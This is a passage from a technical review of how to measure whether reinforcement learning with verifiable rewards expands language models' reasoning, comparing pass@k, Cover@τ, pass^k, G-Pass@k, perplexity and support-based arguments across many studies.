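Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data), testing six checkpoints with 256 samples per problem. Of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the base model solved 711 and failed 265. The table shows the gains and losses by the end of training under increasingly strict thresholds. The thresholds apply to the trained model's successes for gains and to the base model's for losses.

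| Successes required | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Losses outnumber gains by four to one under the loosest threshold and by more than ten to one under the strictest. Chance alone would produce equal numbers of each on average at every threshold, so the imbalance is strong evidence that the run made the model fail problems it used to solve.

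The evidence for real gains is weaker. After two epochs, the model had solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model failed, but only three five times or more. Yuan and colleagues point to 68 problems that the model solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which they think a single lucky sample can't easily explain. But a single unlucky base run could explain many of these, because every checkpoint is compared with the same 256 base samples. If the chance of solving a problem stays at 0.4% per sample throughout training, the base model fails it in all 256 samples 36% of the time, and each later checkpoint solves it at least once 64% of the time. New base samples for the 265 problems would show how many of the gains are real.

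Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call overtraining. Training drew eight samples per problem. Once one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is at least 1/8, which corresponds to a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few solutions. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This supports their explanation, although each result comes from a single training run. Many of these problems were also already solvable within 256 samples, since a problem with a pass@256 of 99% produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time.

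Training can appear to raise or lower coverage depending on which earlier checkpoint the final model is compared with. In Zhou and Li's Countdown run, pass@256 rose from 23% for the base model to 60% at step 50, then fell to 39% for the final model at step 275. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so much of the early rise probably came from learning the format.

Counting every problem that any checkpoint solved exaggerates forgetting. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that up to 25% of benchmark questions were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly by the final model. Random sampling would produce some of these cases even if the model's ability never changed. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly throughout training and samples one answer at each of nine checkpoints, there is a 66% chance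 that it answers correctly at least once before the last checkpoint and incorrectly at the last.

A single training run may also give an unrepresentative list of gains and losses. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 post-training runs, most of them by different groups, on two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters. Among problems that the starting model solved in at least one but fewer than 10% of its samples, more than half of the variation in one run's gains was specific to that run. But gains averaged over several runs were highly consistent, and Duan estimated that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.9 with these averages. The estimate fell to 0.80 and 0.84 for the two models when each side of the comparison used separate samples from the starting model, so reusing the same samples had somewhat exaggerated the agreement.

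The starting model's success rate only weakly predicted which of these problems would improve, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. The two starting models also did not tend to improve on the same problems. Duan cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that problems with equal success rates before RLVR can have different rates afterwards, and that these differences persist when the models are sampled again. One possible reason, which Duan did not test, is that some rare successes come from sound reasoning that training can strengthen, while others come from luck.

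## Measures that require repeated success

A problem counts towards coverage if a single sample is graded correct, even if the model would need another thousand samples to repeat the success. Several other measures count a problem only if the model gets it right repeatedly. These measures filter out most lucky guesses and can reverse the ranking of a starting model and its RLVR version, but they may also filter out the rarely shown abilities that the dispute is about.

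### Cover@τ and its relation to pass@k

*BEYOND PASS@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which a model's success rate p is at least τ. At τ = 0.2, a problem counts only if the model solves it in at least a fifth of its samples. Researchers can estimate each p from the counts they already have for pass@k, without drawing new samples.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. The derivative of 1 − (1 − τ)^k with respect to τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so for one problem with success rate p

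1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral adds up the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) over every threshold that the problem meets. Averaging over all problems gives, at each threshold, the share of problems that meet it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights form a beta distribution with parameters 1 and k. At k = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts towards very low success rates.

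| k | Half the weight lies below | 95% of the weight lies below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | τ = 50% | τ = 95% |
| 10 | τ = 6.7% | τ = 26% |
| 100 | τ = 0.69% | τ = 3.0% |
| 1,024 | τ = 0.068% | τ = 0.29% |

Pass@1024 depends almost entirely on how many problems the model solves in more than a few tenths of a percent of attempts. A problem it solves 1% of the time counts almost as much as one it solves every time.

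Dragoi and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A has p = 0.5 on every problem, while model B has p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. Model A's pass@k rises to 99.9% at k = 10, while model B's stays at 50% for every k, so the pass@k curves never show model B ahead. The Cover@τ curves show model B ahead when τ is above 0.5, because it covers 50% of the problems at every threshold above zero, while model A covers 100% up to τ = 0.5 and none above it. Someone who can check answers and retry should prefer model A, but model B may be preferable if the problems are of a known kind and the first answer has to be used.

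The paper describes Cover@τ as richer than pass@k, which is true for any single k. But on a benchmark of M problems, the exact values of pass@1 to pass@M together determine all M success rates, and so the whole Cover@τ curve. In practice, sampling noise makes it hopeless to recover the curve this way, and a direct plot of Cover@τ is much easier to interpret.

The identity also implies that two models' pass@k curves cross at most as often as their Cover@τ curves do, which Liu (2026) proves in effect in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. The pass@k curves may cross less often. For example, the Cover@τ curves of models A and B cross at τ = 0.5, but their pass@k curves only touch at k = 1. Liu also argues that reinforcement learning can't expand the set of problems a model can solve. That argument assumes, as a simplification, that training only moves probability among a fixed set of solution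 strategies, which is largely the point in dispute. The limit on crossings doesn't need this assumption.

### A task with 30 possible answers

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods on OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. They call this starting model the base model, but it is instruction-tuned.

The test set for one OMEGA task, on probability, has only 30 distinct correct answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, the starting model solves every problem at least once. This is very weak evidence of its ability, because guessing uniformly among the 30 values would solve about 99% of the problems with only 128 guesses each.

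The Cover@τ curve distinguishes the guesser from the starting model much better. The guesser has a success rate of 1 in 30 on every problem, so it covers every problem up to τ = 0.033 and none above it. The starting model solves some problems more often than that, but its coverage falls quickly as τ rises and is already much lower at τ = 0.2. A model trained with KL-Cov, which penalises some updates to keep the model's entropy from collapsing, covers the most problems at almost every threshold.

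The researchers also tested the models on a version of this task that differed from the training problems. All of them had poor accuracy at k = 1, and the starting model was well ahead at large k. In the Cover@τ plot, it leads only at thresholds below about 0.01, and its coverage has dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. If this version also has about 30 possible answers, a uniform guesser would do even better at every threshold where the starting model leads. The crossover on this task is therefore no evidence of a hidden skill, although some of the rare successes could still be sound.

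The next table gives average results for five OMEGA tasks and results for an integration task from Reasoning Gym, another generated collection. In both cases, the test problems differ from the training problems. The last row uses He and colleagues' reward for improbable correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | OMEGA: pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 | Integrals: pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 |
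|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| Rewarding improbable answers | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 |

On OMEGA, the starting model loses nearly all its coverage between τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8, while the GRPO model keeps about half. On the integrals, the starting model keeps 71% of its coverage and the GRPO model 74%. How consistently the starting model repeats its successes therefore depends on the task. The choice of threshold also changes which training method looks best. On the integrals, GRPO leads at τ = 0.2, but KL-Cov and PPO are well ahead of it at τ = 0.8.

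These averages are less relevant to the dispute than the probability curves. A model with a 20% success rate on a problem will solve it within 14 samples about 96% of the time, so that ability is not hidden. The thresholds in the table are far above the success rates that determine pass@1024, and a starting model could trail at both and still lead at τ = 0.003.

A high threshold excludes random guessing, but a model that has memorised an answer, or that always takes the same flawed shortcut to it, can still be right in nearly every sample. DAPO-Qwen-32B may have done this on the AIME problem that it almost always answered correctly even though the judge usually rejected its reasoning. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that they check only final answers and note that Cover@τ could be combined with a check of the reasoning.

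### All attempts correct, or most of them

People who deploy agents have a more practical reason to require repeated success. A customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time, with nobody to pick its best attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success rate p, this chance is p^k, and its unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

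In their benchmark, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the grader compares the company's final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks at k = 1, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had a success rate of 61%, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed most of the time on others.

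Pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ, but its weights, kτ^(k−1), favour high thresholds. At k = 8, half the weight lies above τ = 0.92. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average, while the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it gives 0.33, while the unbiased estimate is 0.22. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, gives formulas for both.

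*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do, and suggests that a low pass^k with a high pass@k means success depends heavily on chance exploration. That inference is reasonable for small k, but at large k the gap appears for any agent that isn't perfect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@20 of almost 100% and a pass^20 of 12%.

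In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a share τ of k attempts are correct. It covers the range between pass@k and pass^k. It equals pass@k when τ is close to 0, because one correct attempt is enough, and pass^k when τ = 1, because all k attempts must be correct. They tested models from 2024 with 48 samples per problem and k = 16. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average accuracy of 60.3% on AIME 2024 problems, but the chance that all 16 attempts were correct averaged 15.6%.

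The following table shows what a single problem contributes to each measure, depending on the model's success rate.

| Success rate p | Pass@16 | G-Pass@16, τ = 0.75 | Pass^16 | Cover@0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 98% | 19% | 100% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Cover@τ applies its threshold to a model's success rate on each problem, so a problem counts fully or not at all, while G-Pass@k applies its threshold to a batch of k attempts, in which the model can do better or worse than its success rate. At τ = 0.75, a model with a success rate of 0.5 passes 31% of the time when k = 4 and 3.8% when k = 16, and this chance approaches zero as k grows. G-Pass@k also can't distinguish between low thresholds when k is small. At k = 16, every threshold up to 1/16, or about 6%, requires one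 correct attempt, so it gives the same result as pass@16.

### Whether a threshold defines hidden ability away

The claim that base models have hidden abilities is about skills that appear rarely. A measure that ignores rare successes can't test that claim, and a researcher who defines ability as a success rate of at least 20% has ruled out hidden ability in advance. For example, if a model produces a formal proof that the checker accepts once in 1,000 samples, the proof is valid, but Cover@0.2 doesn't count the problem as solved.

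Cover@0.2 can miss losses in the same way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the starting model solves them, and argues that RLVR causes losses on "boundary" problems, where correct answers are rare and training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a right one. Drawing many samples is also most useful on these problems. If training cut the success rate on such a problem from 1% to zero, Cover@0.2 would be unchanged.

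A low success rate can also have causes unrelated to the skill being tested. The base model in Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment rarely used a valid format, so Cover@0.2 would have given it little credit. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this view, reliability matters only across samples in which the model attempts the task. This standard would be fairer to base models, which often produce text that doesn't address the question. But it requires a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as an attempt, because a researcher who excluded every careless sample could make almost any model look reliable.

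The best reply to the objection is that τ can be set just above the success rate of guessing instead of at 0.2. On AIME, where a uniform guesser is right 0.1% of the time, a threshold of 0.5% would exclude most problems solved by luck and keep any skill that appears at least once in 200 samples. On code and formal proof, where guesses almost never pass, τ could be lower still. On four-option multiple-choice questions, τ would have to exceed 25%, which would exclude rare skills, but no count of correct answers could distinguish a rare skill from luck on such questions.

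Choosing τ this way requires an estimate of how often the model guesses correctly, which may differ from the uniform rate. The test with truncated AIME 2025 problems suggests a rate of about 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, though this estimate rests on only two successes. If the rate is that high, a threshold of 0.5% leaves almost no margin. The rate also varies between problems, since a model that favours certain numbers will guess some answers far more often than others. A model could also have a real but very rare skill and still fall below the threshold, for example if it reasoned soundly in 0.05% of samples and repeated one wrong answer in the rest.

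A test that requires repeated success also needs enough samples to distinguish a model's success rate from a guesser's. In 1,024 samples, a guesser with p = 0.1% averages one success and a model with p = 0.5% averages five. If five successes are required, the guesser passes 0.4% of the time, but the model passes only 58% of the time. With 4,096 samples and 12 required successes, the guesser passes 0.1% of the time and the model 98%. Twelve successes in 4,096 samples is a rate of 0.3%, which lies between the two true rates.

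Noise blurs the Cover@τ curve more when there are fewer samples. Milletarì and Kundu point out that tasks with identical success rates can have different measured rates after a limited number of attempts. If a model has p = 2% on every problem, its true Cover@0.025 is zero, but with 128 samples per problem, about a quarter of the problems would appear to meet the threshold. Researchers should choose τ before they see the results, or publish the whole curve with the chance rate marked on it.

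### Ten additions in one problem

A model's success rate also depends on how much work a single problem requires. Suppose a base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time, and its RLVR version does so 99.98% of the time. If a problem consists of several such additions and counts as solved only when every sum is right, then the success rate, assuming independent errors, is the single-addition rate raised to the power of the number of additions.

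| Additions per problem | Base model, p | Base model, pass@1024 | RLVR model, p | Base samples needed to match one RLVR attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 100% | 99.98% | 20 |
| 2 | 12% | 100% | 99.96% | 60 |
| 5 | 0.53% | 99.5% | 99.9% | about 1,300 |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.8% | 99.8% | about 225,000 |

The models and their skill at addition are the same in every row. With one addition per problem, pass@1024 suggests that RLVR taught the base model nothing new, but with ten, it suggests that the model gained an almost entirely new ability. The crossovers that Yue and colleagues found at tens or hundreds of samples therefore depend on the size of their benchmark problems as well as on the models.

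Cover@τ has the same weakness. At τ = 0.2, the base model gets full credit for single additions and none for pairs. Combining tasks also requires repeated success, because the chance of getting ten additions right in one problem equals pass^10 for a single addition. A long problem with one final answer therefore tests reliability, even when the researcher reports only pass@k.

The calculation assumes that errors within a sample are independent, which may not be true. If the base model used a sound method in 35% of its samples and got every sum right in those, its success rate on ten additions would still be 35%.

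Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested how far success on long problems depends on success at each step. They invented four symbolic systems, including an encrypted number line and a simplified Enigma machine. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, most of them instruction-tuned, on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. After training, the product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96 where the relationship held. Before training, some Llama and Gemma models failed so often that there was little success to predict.

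Before training, the models had failed many of the longer problems in all 128 samples. After training only on single operations, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the problems they solved. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR can create a new capability by making existing steps more reliable. In their example of a five-step problem, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%.

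They classify the problem as one the model cannot solve before training, because its 0.24% success rate is well below their cutoff of 2.3%, the upper bound on p after 128 failures. But a model with that success rate has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 samples, in which case Yue and colleagues would count it as within the model's scope from the start. Both descriptions are consistent with the same success rate, so anyone claiming that RLVR did or didn't add an ability has to state how large a task they mean and how often the model must succeed.

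## Likelihood and support: what the model could produce

Drawing n samples reveals little about successes much rarer than one in n. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely the model is to write a given solution without having to sample it. They feed in the problem and the solution, read off the probability of each token in the solution given the text before it, and multiply these probabilities together. This takes one pass through the model, however improbable the solution is.

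### Perplexity and the test on two AIME problems

The product shrinks as a text gets longer, so researchers usually report perplexity, which adjusts for length. For a text of T tokens with total probability P,

perplexity = P^(−1/T).

A text's perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and the perplexity is 1.41. If every token had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

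Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether a base model can already produce the reasoning of its RLVR version. For each of two randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems, they collected 16 responses from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from its RLVR version, and eight from o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. They then measured the base model's perplexity on each response. Its perplexities on the RLVR responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They concluded that all the reasoning paths the RLVR model uses are already present in the base model's sampling distribution.

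Two problems are very few for a claim about all reasoning paths. Neither could have been a problem that only the RLVR model solved, because in the published lists for AIME 2024, the base model solved every problem that the RLVR model did.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) applied the test to whole benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem. As training went on, the RLVR model's responses became steadily more probable under the base model, while the base model's original solutions, right or wrong, became less probable under the trained model. Training tended to improve performance on problems that the base model often solved and worsen it on problems that the base model rarely solved. These findings make it much less likely that the result on two problems was due to chance.

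*SAGE* (2026) presents RLVR variants designed to explore more widely and compares them with ordinary GRPO on two AIME geometry problems, with 64 responses per model. The variants produced more responses with high perplexity under the base model, which the paper interprets as evidence that they can still produce rare lines of reasoning. But nonsense also has high perplexity, so the result is evidence of unusual reasoning only to the extent that those responses are correct.

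### Why a low-perplexity text may never appear

A text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of 1.2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−79). No feasible number of samples would include it. Nearly every long text a model writes has a similarly tiny probability, so the low probability doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem either.

Even when a text's perplexity is below the model's usual range, the model may almost never produce similar texts. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Among all sequences of 1,000 tosses, the most probable is all heads, with a perplexity of 1.11, while a typical sequence has a perplexity of about 1.38. But all heads would come up only about once in 10^46 attempts, because nearly all the probability is spread over the vast number of sequences with about 100 tails. RLVR usually concentrates a model's choices on its most probable tokens,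 and this alone can move its responses to the low end of the base model's perplexity range.

If RLVR only favoured texts that were already probable, sampling the base model with the same preference should produce the same gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw texts in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it did no better overall than always picking the most probable token, and the share of responses that ended in repetition doubled to 13%. These results come from one configuration with an 8,192-token limit, but they suggest that the RLVR model's solutions aren't simply the base model's most probable texts.

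Perplexity can also hide a single step that the base model would almost never take. If each of a solution's 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 0.905, the solution's perplexity is 1.105. If the probability of one token drops to one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.120. But if every correct solution needs that token at that point, the base model's success rate is at most one in a million.

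Starting with an improbable token may make no difference to a model's accuracy. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their responses with less likely tokens. Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model, gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million. Its accuracy was nearly the same after either. The base version spread its probability more evenly, but its accuracy fell from 70% after the most likely token to 55% after the twentieth. A very low token probability can therefore mean that a step is beyond the model, or only that the model usually begins differently.

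The probability of one solution also understates p, because many different texts solve the same problem. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that lead to the correct answer. Suppose the 1,000-token solution with perplexity 1.2 has 256 places where either of two words would work equally well. It then has 2^256, or about 10^77, versions. If each version has the same probability of about 10^(−79), together they give a success rate of about 0.8%. Nobody can list all the correct texts for a real problem, so researchers can't calculate p by adding up likelihoods.

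Style affects perplexity too. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) uses perplexity under a fixed model to measure how far training has changed a model's style. A correct solution in an unfamiliar style can therefore have a higher perplexity than a wrong one in a familiar style. In the test by Yue and colleagues, the RLVR model was trained from the base model and may have kept much of its style, so its responses would probably have had low perplexity even if their key ideas were new.

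Low perplexity can also reflect recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) followed perplexity while models trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. For Qwen, the perplexity of the answers fell on MATH-500, AIME and Minerva, which the paper treats as contaminated, but not on the newer LiveMathBench. LLaMA and OLMo showed no such fall. The classification of Minerva is open to question, since Qwen2.5 models could complete almost none of its problems from memory in *Reasoning or Memorization?*

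### Scoring solutions token by token

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) looks at where improbable tokens occur instead of averaging over the whole text. It takes failed solutions, keeps the good part of each, and adds a corrected continuation. In three examples scored under Llama-3.1-8B, the improbable tokens clustered in the first eight sentences of the correction, where tokens were on average three to five times less probable than later ones. One correction started by rewriting both sides of an equation as powers of the same number, after which the rest was easy to predict.

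*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares solutions a model wrote alone with solutions it wrote with hints along the way. Under the model's base version, median perplexity was 1.28 for the unaided solutions and 1.46 for the hinted ones. The number of places where the base version's prediction of the next token was very uncertain rose much more, from 1.0 to 9.9 per thousand tokens. This count is more informative than perplexity, which averages over all tokens, but it includes harmless choices of wording as well as choices of method.

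RLVR seems to change relatively few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that, at the positions where base and RLVR models differ most, the RLVR model's preferred token was usually already among the base model's top candidates, and that training rarely promoted a token that had been highly unlikely. This supports the view that RLVR selects among existing options. It is weaker evidence about complete solutions, because a series of fairly probable choices can be very improbable as a whole, as with the ten additions in one problem.

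Zhang and colleagues measured how much those few tokens matter by generating text from the base model and substituting the RLVR model's top choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. They made this substitution at 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per response. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% for the base model to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%.

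Part of the gain came from the opening word. The RLVR model habitually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's own most probable token at later disagreements raised it only to 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the RLVR model's choices. The experiment shows that the base model can write nearly all of a successful solution when another model makes the critical choices, but not how often it would make those choices unaided.

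Researchers can distinguish a critical token from an unusual but harmless one by measuring the success rate before and after it. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) generates 64 continuations from each position in a solution and looks for sudden drops in the success rate. When such a token had caused a solution to fail, removing the token and continuing from that point could restore the model's performance.

This approach measures the quantity that perplexity leaves out, but it takes a lot of computation and has limited precision. The researchers stopped once the measured success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row, a total of 1,280 failed continuations, and treated the solution as unrecoverable. If the true rate was the same throughout, it could still have been as high as 0.23%, which would give a pass@1024 of 91%.

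### Literal and practical support

The claim that RLVR stays within what a base model could produce is often phrased in terms of support, the set of outcomes to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. A language model calculates its token probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Without truncation, the support of every such model therefore contains every finite text, including a correct proof of every provable theorem. RLVR can't add anything to this set, so the claim is trivially true under this definition.

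Decoding settings can shrink literal support. *Top-b* (2026), which proposes a truncation rule, calls the tokens that remain after truncation the truncated support. Yue and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If one token is almost certain and another has a probability of one in a million, this temperature lowers the second to about one in 10 billion, and top-p then removes it. The solution with one decisive token would have a perplexity of 1.120 under the untruncated model, but its probability under these settings would be exactly zero.

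Truncation that keeps nearly all the probability can still exclude the token that decides what kind of response the model gives. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) examined 500 prompts to which a version of Llama-3.1-8B should reply in ordinary text. The 32 most probable first tokens held 99.98% of the probability, but they never included the token that starts a call to a software tool, whose median rank was about 106,000. The omission did not harm the output here, because a tool call would have been wrong.

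Under a more useful definition, from *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a question is accessible if the model's success rate on it exceeds a small threshold ε. The share of accessible questions is essentially Cover@τ with a very low τ. The definition combines all correct responses to a question, so it avoids the problem of scoring one text at a time. It applies to the model together with its decoding settings.

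With a threshold, RLVR can expand what is accessible without adding anything to literal support. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor a and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the original success rate is c, the new one is

ac / (1 − c + ac).

With c = 1 in 10,000 and a = 10,000, the success rate rises to 50%. The question becomes accessible if ε is 1%, but it was already accessible if ε is 1 in 100,000.

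Under this idealised update, the success rate never falls for any question, so no question becomes inaccessible. Real training uses a limited number of samples and changes weights that the model uses for every question, so it can raise the success rate on one question and lower it on another.

### Questions gained and lost in *The Invisible Leash*

Wu and colleagues can't observe success rates directly, so they compare the sets of problems that models can solve, as the problem-by-problem studies do, but with many more samples. For each mathematics question, they drew 8,192 responses from models with up to 7 billion parameters and 4,096 from larger ones. For each science, coding, logic or factual question, they drew 2,048 from the smaller models and 1,024 from the larger ones. All the starting models in the table had already been tuned, most of them by distillation from DeepSeek-R1.

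| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

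Every model lost more questions than it gained. The second version of ProRL-1.5B lost 3.6 questions for each one it gained, close to its ratio on the much harder MATH-Beyond problems. Chance can't explain that imbalance or the losses of the 7-billion-parameter models. But Phi4 lost 23 questions and gained 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three if its true success rates had stayed the same. A small OLMo model that Wu and colleagues tested with 256 samples per question lost 104 and gained 83, which is also compatible with chance.

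Guessing is a problem at large budgets. Guessing uniformly 8,192 times per problem would cover 99.97% of AIME. On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model covered 93.3% and the first version of ProRL covered 83.3%. Both results are below what guessing would achieve, so the difference between them isn't evidence that ProRL lost the ability to solve problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances by the grader can also affect the counts at large budgets.

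The coding results are more convincing because guesses rarely pass a set of tests. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, the first version of ProRL lost 24 problems and gained 11. If the success rates hadn't changed, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

For AceReason-Nemotron-7B, its developers reported a steady 10-point lead over the starting model on LiveCodeBench v6 up to k = 1,024. But in Wu and colleagues' coding tests with 2,048 samples, the trained model scored 63.4% and the starting model 64.1%. Doubling the number of samples should not erase such a lead, so the two groups probably used different problems or settings.

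On puzzles, the answer depends heavily on the number of samples. In one graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 88% of the puzzles with a single attempt and its starting model solved none. The starting model's coverage rose to 41% after 1,024 samples, 76% after 2,048 and 90% after 4,096. If each puzzle had a fixed success rate and 59% remained unsolved after 1,024 samples, at least 0.59², or 35%, should remain unsolved on average after 2,048. Only 24% did. The scores suggest a set of only about 50 puzzles, so sampling noise may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues had clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats, so these gains are less likely than the zebra-puzzle gains in the Guru experiment to come from formatting.

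To test whether further training in general causes such losses, Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways and drew 256 samples per question. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning with DAPO lost 34 questions and gained 12. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, lost 18 and gained 28. The DAPO model was still more accurate with one sample, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

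Yao and colleagues argue that RLVR narrows a model's range at first but can widen it if training continues long enough. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite in a DAPO run they tracked for 300 steps. The model gained some coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva partway through but ended below its starting point on both. On OlympiadBench, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. However, 300 steps may be too few to test Yao and colleagues' claim.

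*The Invisible Leash* also links perplexity to these gains and losses. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ProRL and its starting model. On AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model solved, the perplexity of R1's solutions rose from 1.24 before RLVR to 1.39 after. On OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, it fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Both changes were in the expected direction, but the OlympiadBench gains probably involve very few problems, since the first version of ProRL gained three.

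Absolute perplexity values are less useful for deciding what a model can solve. On AIME 2025 problems that only the starting model solved, R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.39 under that model, almost the same as the 1.41 for OlympiadBench problems it failed. The starting model had also learned from R1's reasoning, so it would assign R1's solutions low perplexity even when their content was difficult. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, R1's solutions had a perplexity of 1.82 under the starting model, compared with 8.76 for Sonnet 4's.

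### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

Repeated sampling also gives some information about outputs that haven't appeared. The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability that the next sample will be new:

probability of something new ≈ number of outputs seen exactly once / number of samples.

I. J. Good published the rule in 1953, reporting work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

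Suppose ten samples for a problem give the answer 12 five times, 7 twice, and 30, 45 and 8 once each. Three of the ten samples gave an answer that no other sample gave, so the eleventh has an estimated 30% chance of giving a new answer. If the correct answer isn't among the five seen so far, the model's success rate can't exceed the true chance of a new answer, because the correct answer is only one of the possible new ones.

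The rule follows from an identity that *Forking* (2026) sets out. An output with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 samples with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)^n. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)^n, the probability that the output is missing from the first n samples and appears in the next one. Summing this over all outputs gives the expected probability of a new output after n samples. Using n samples instead of n + 1 makes little difference when n is large.

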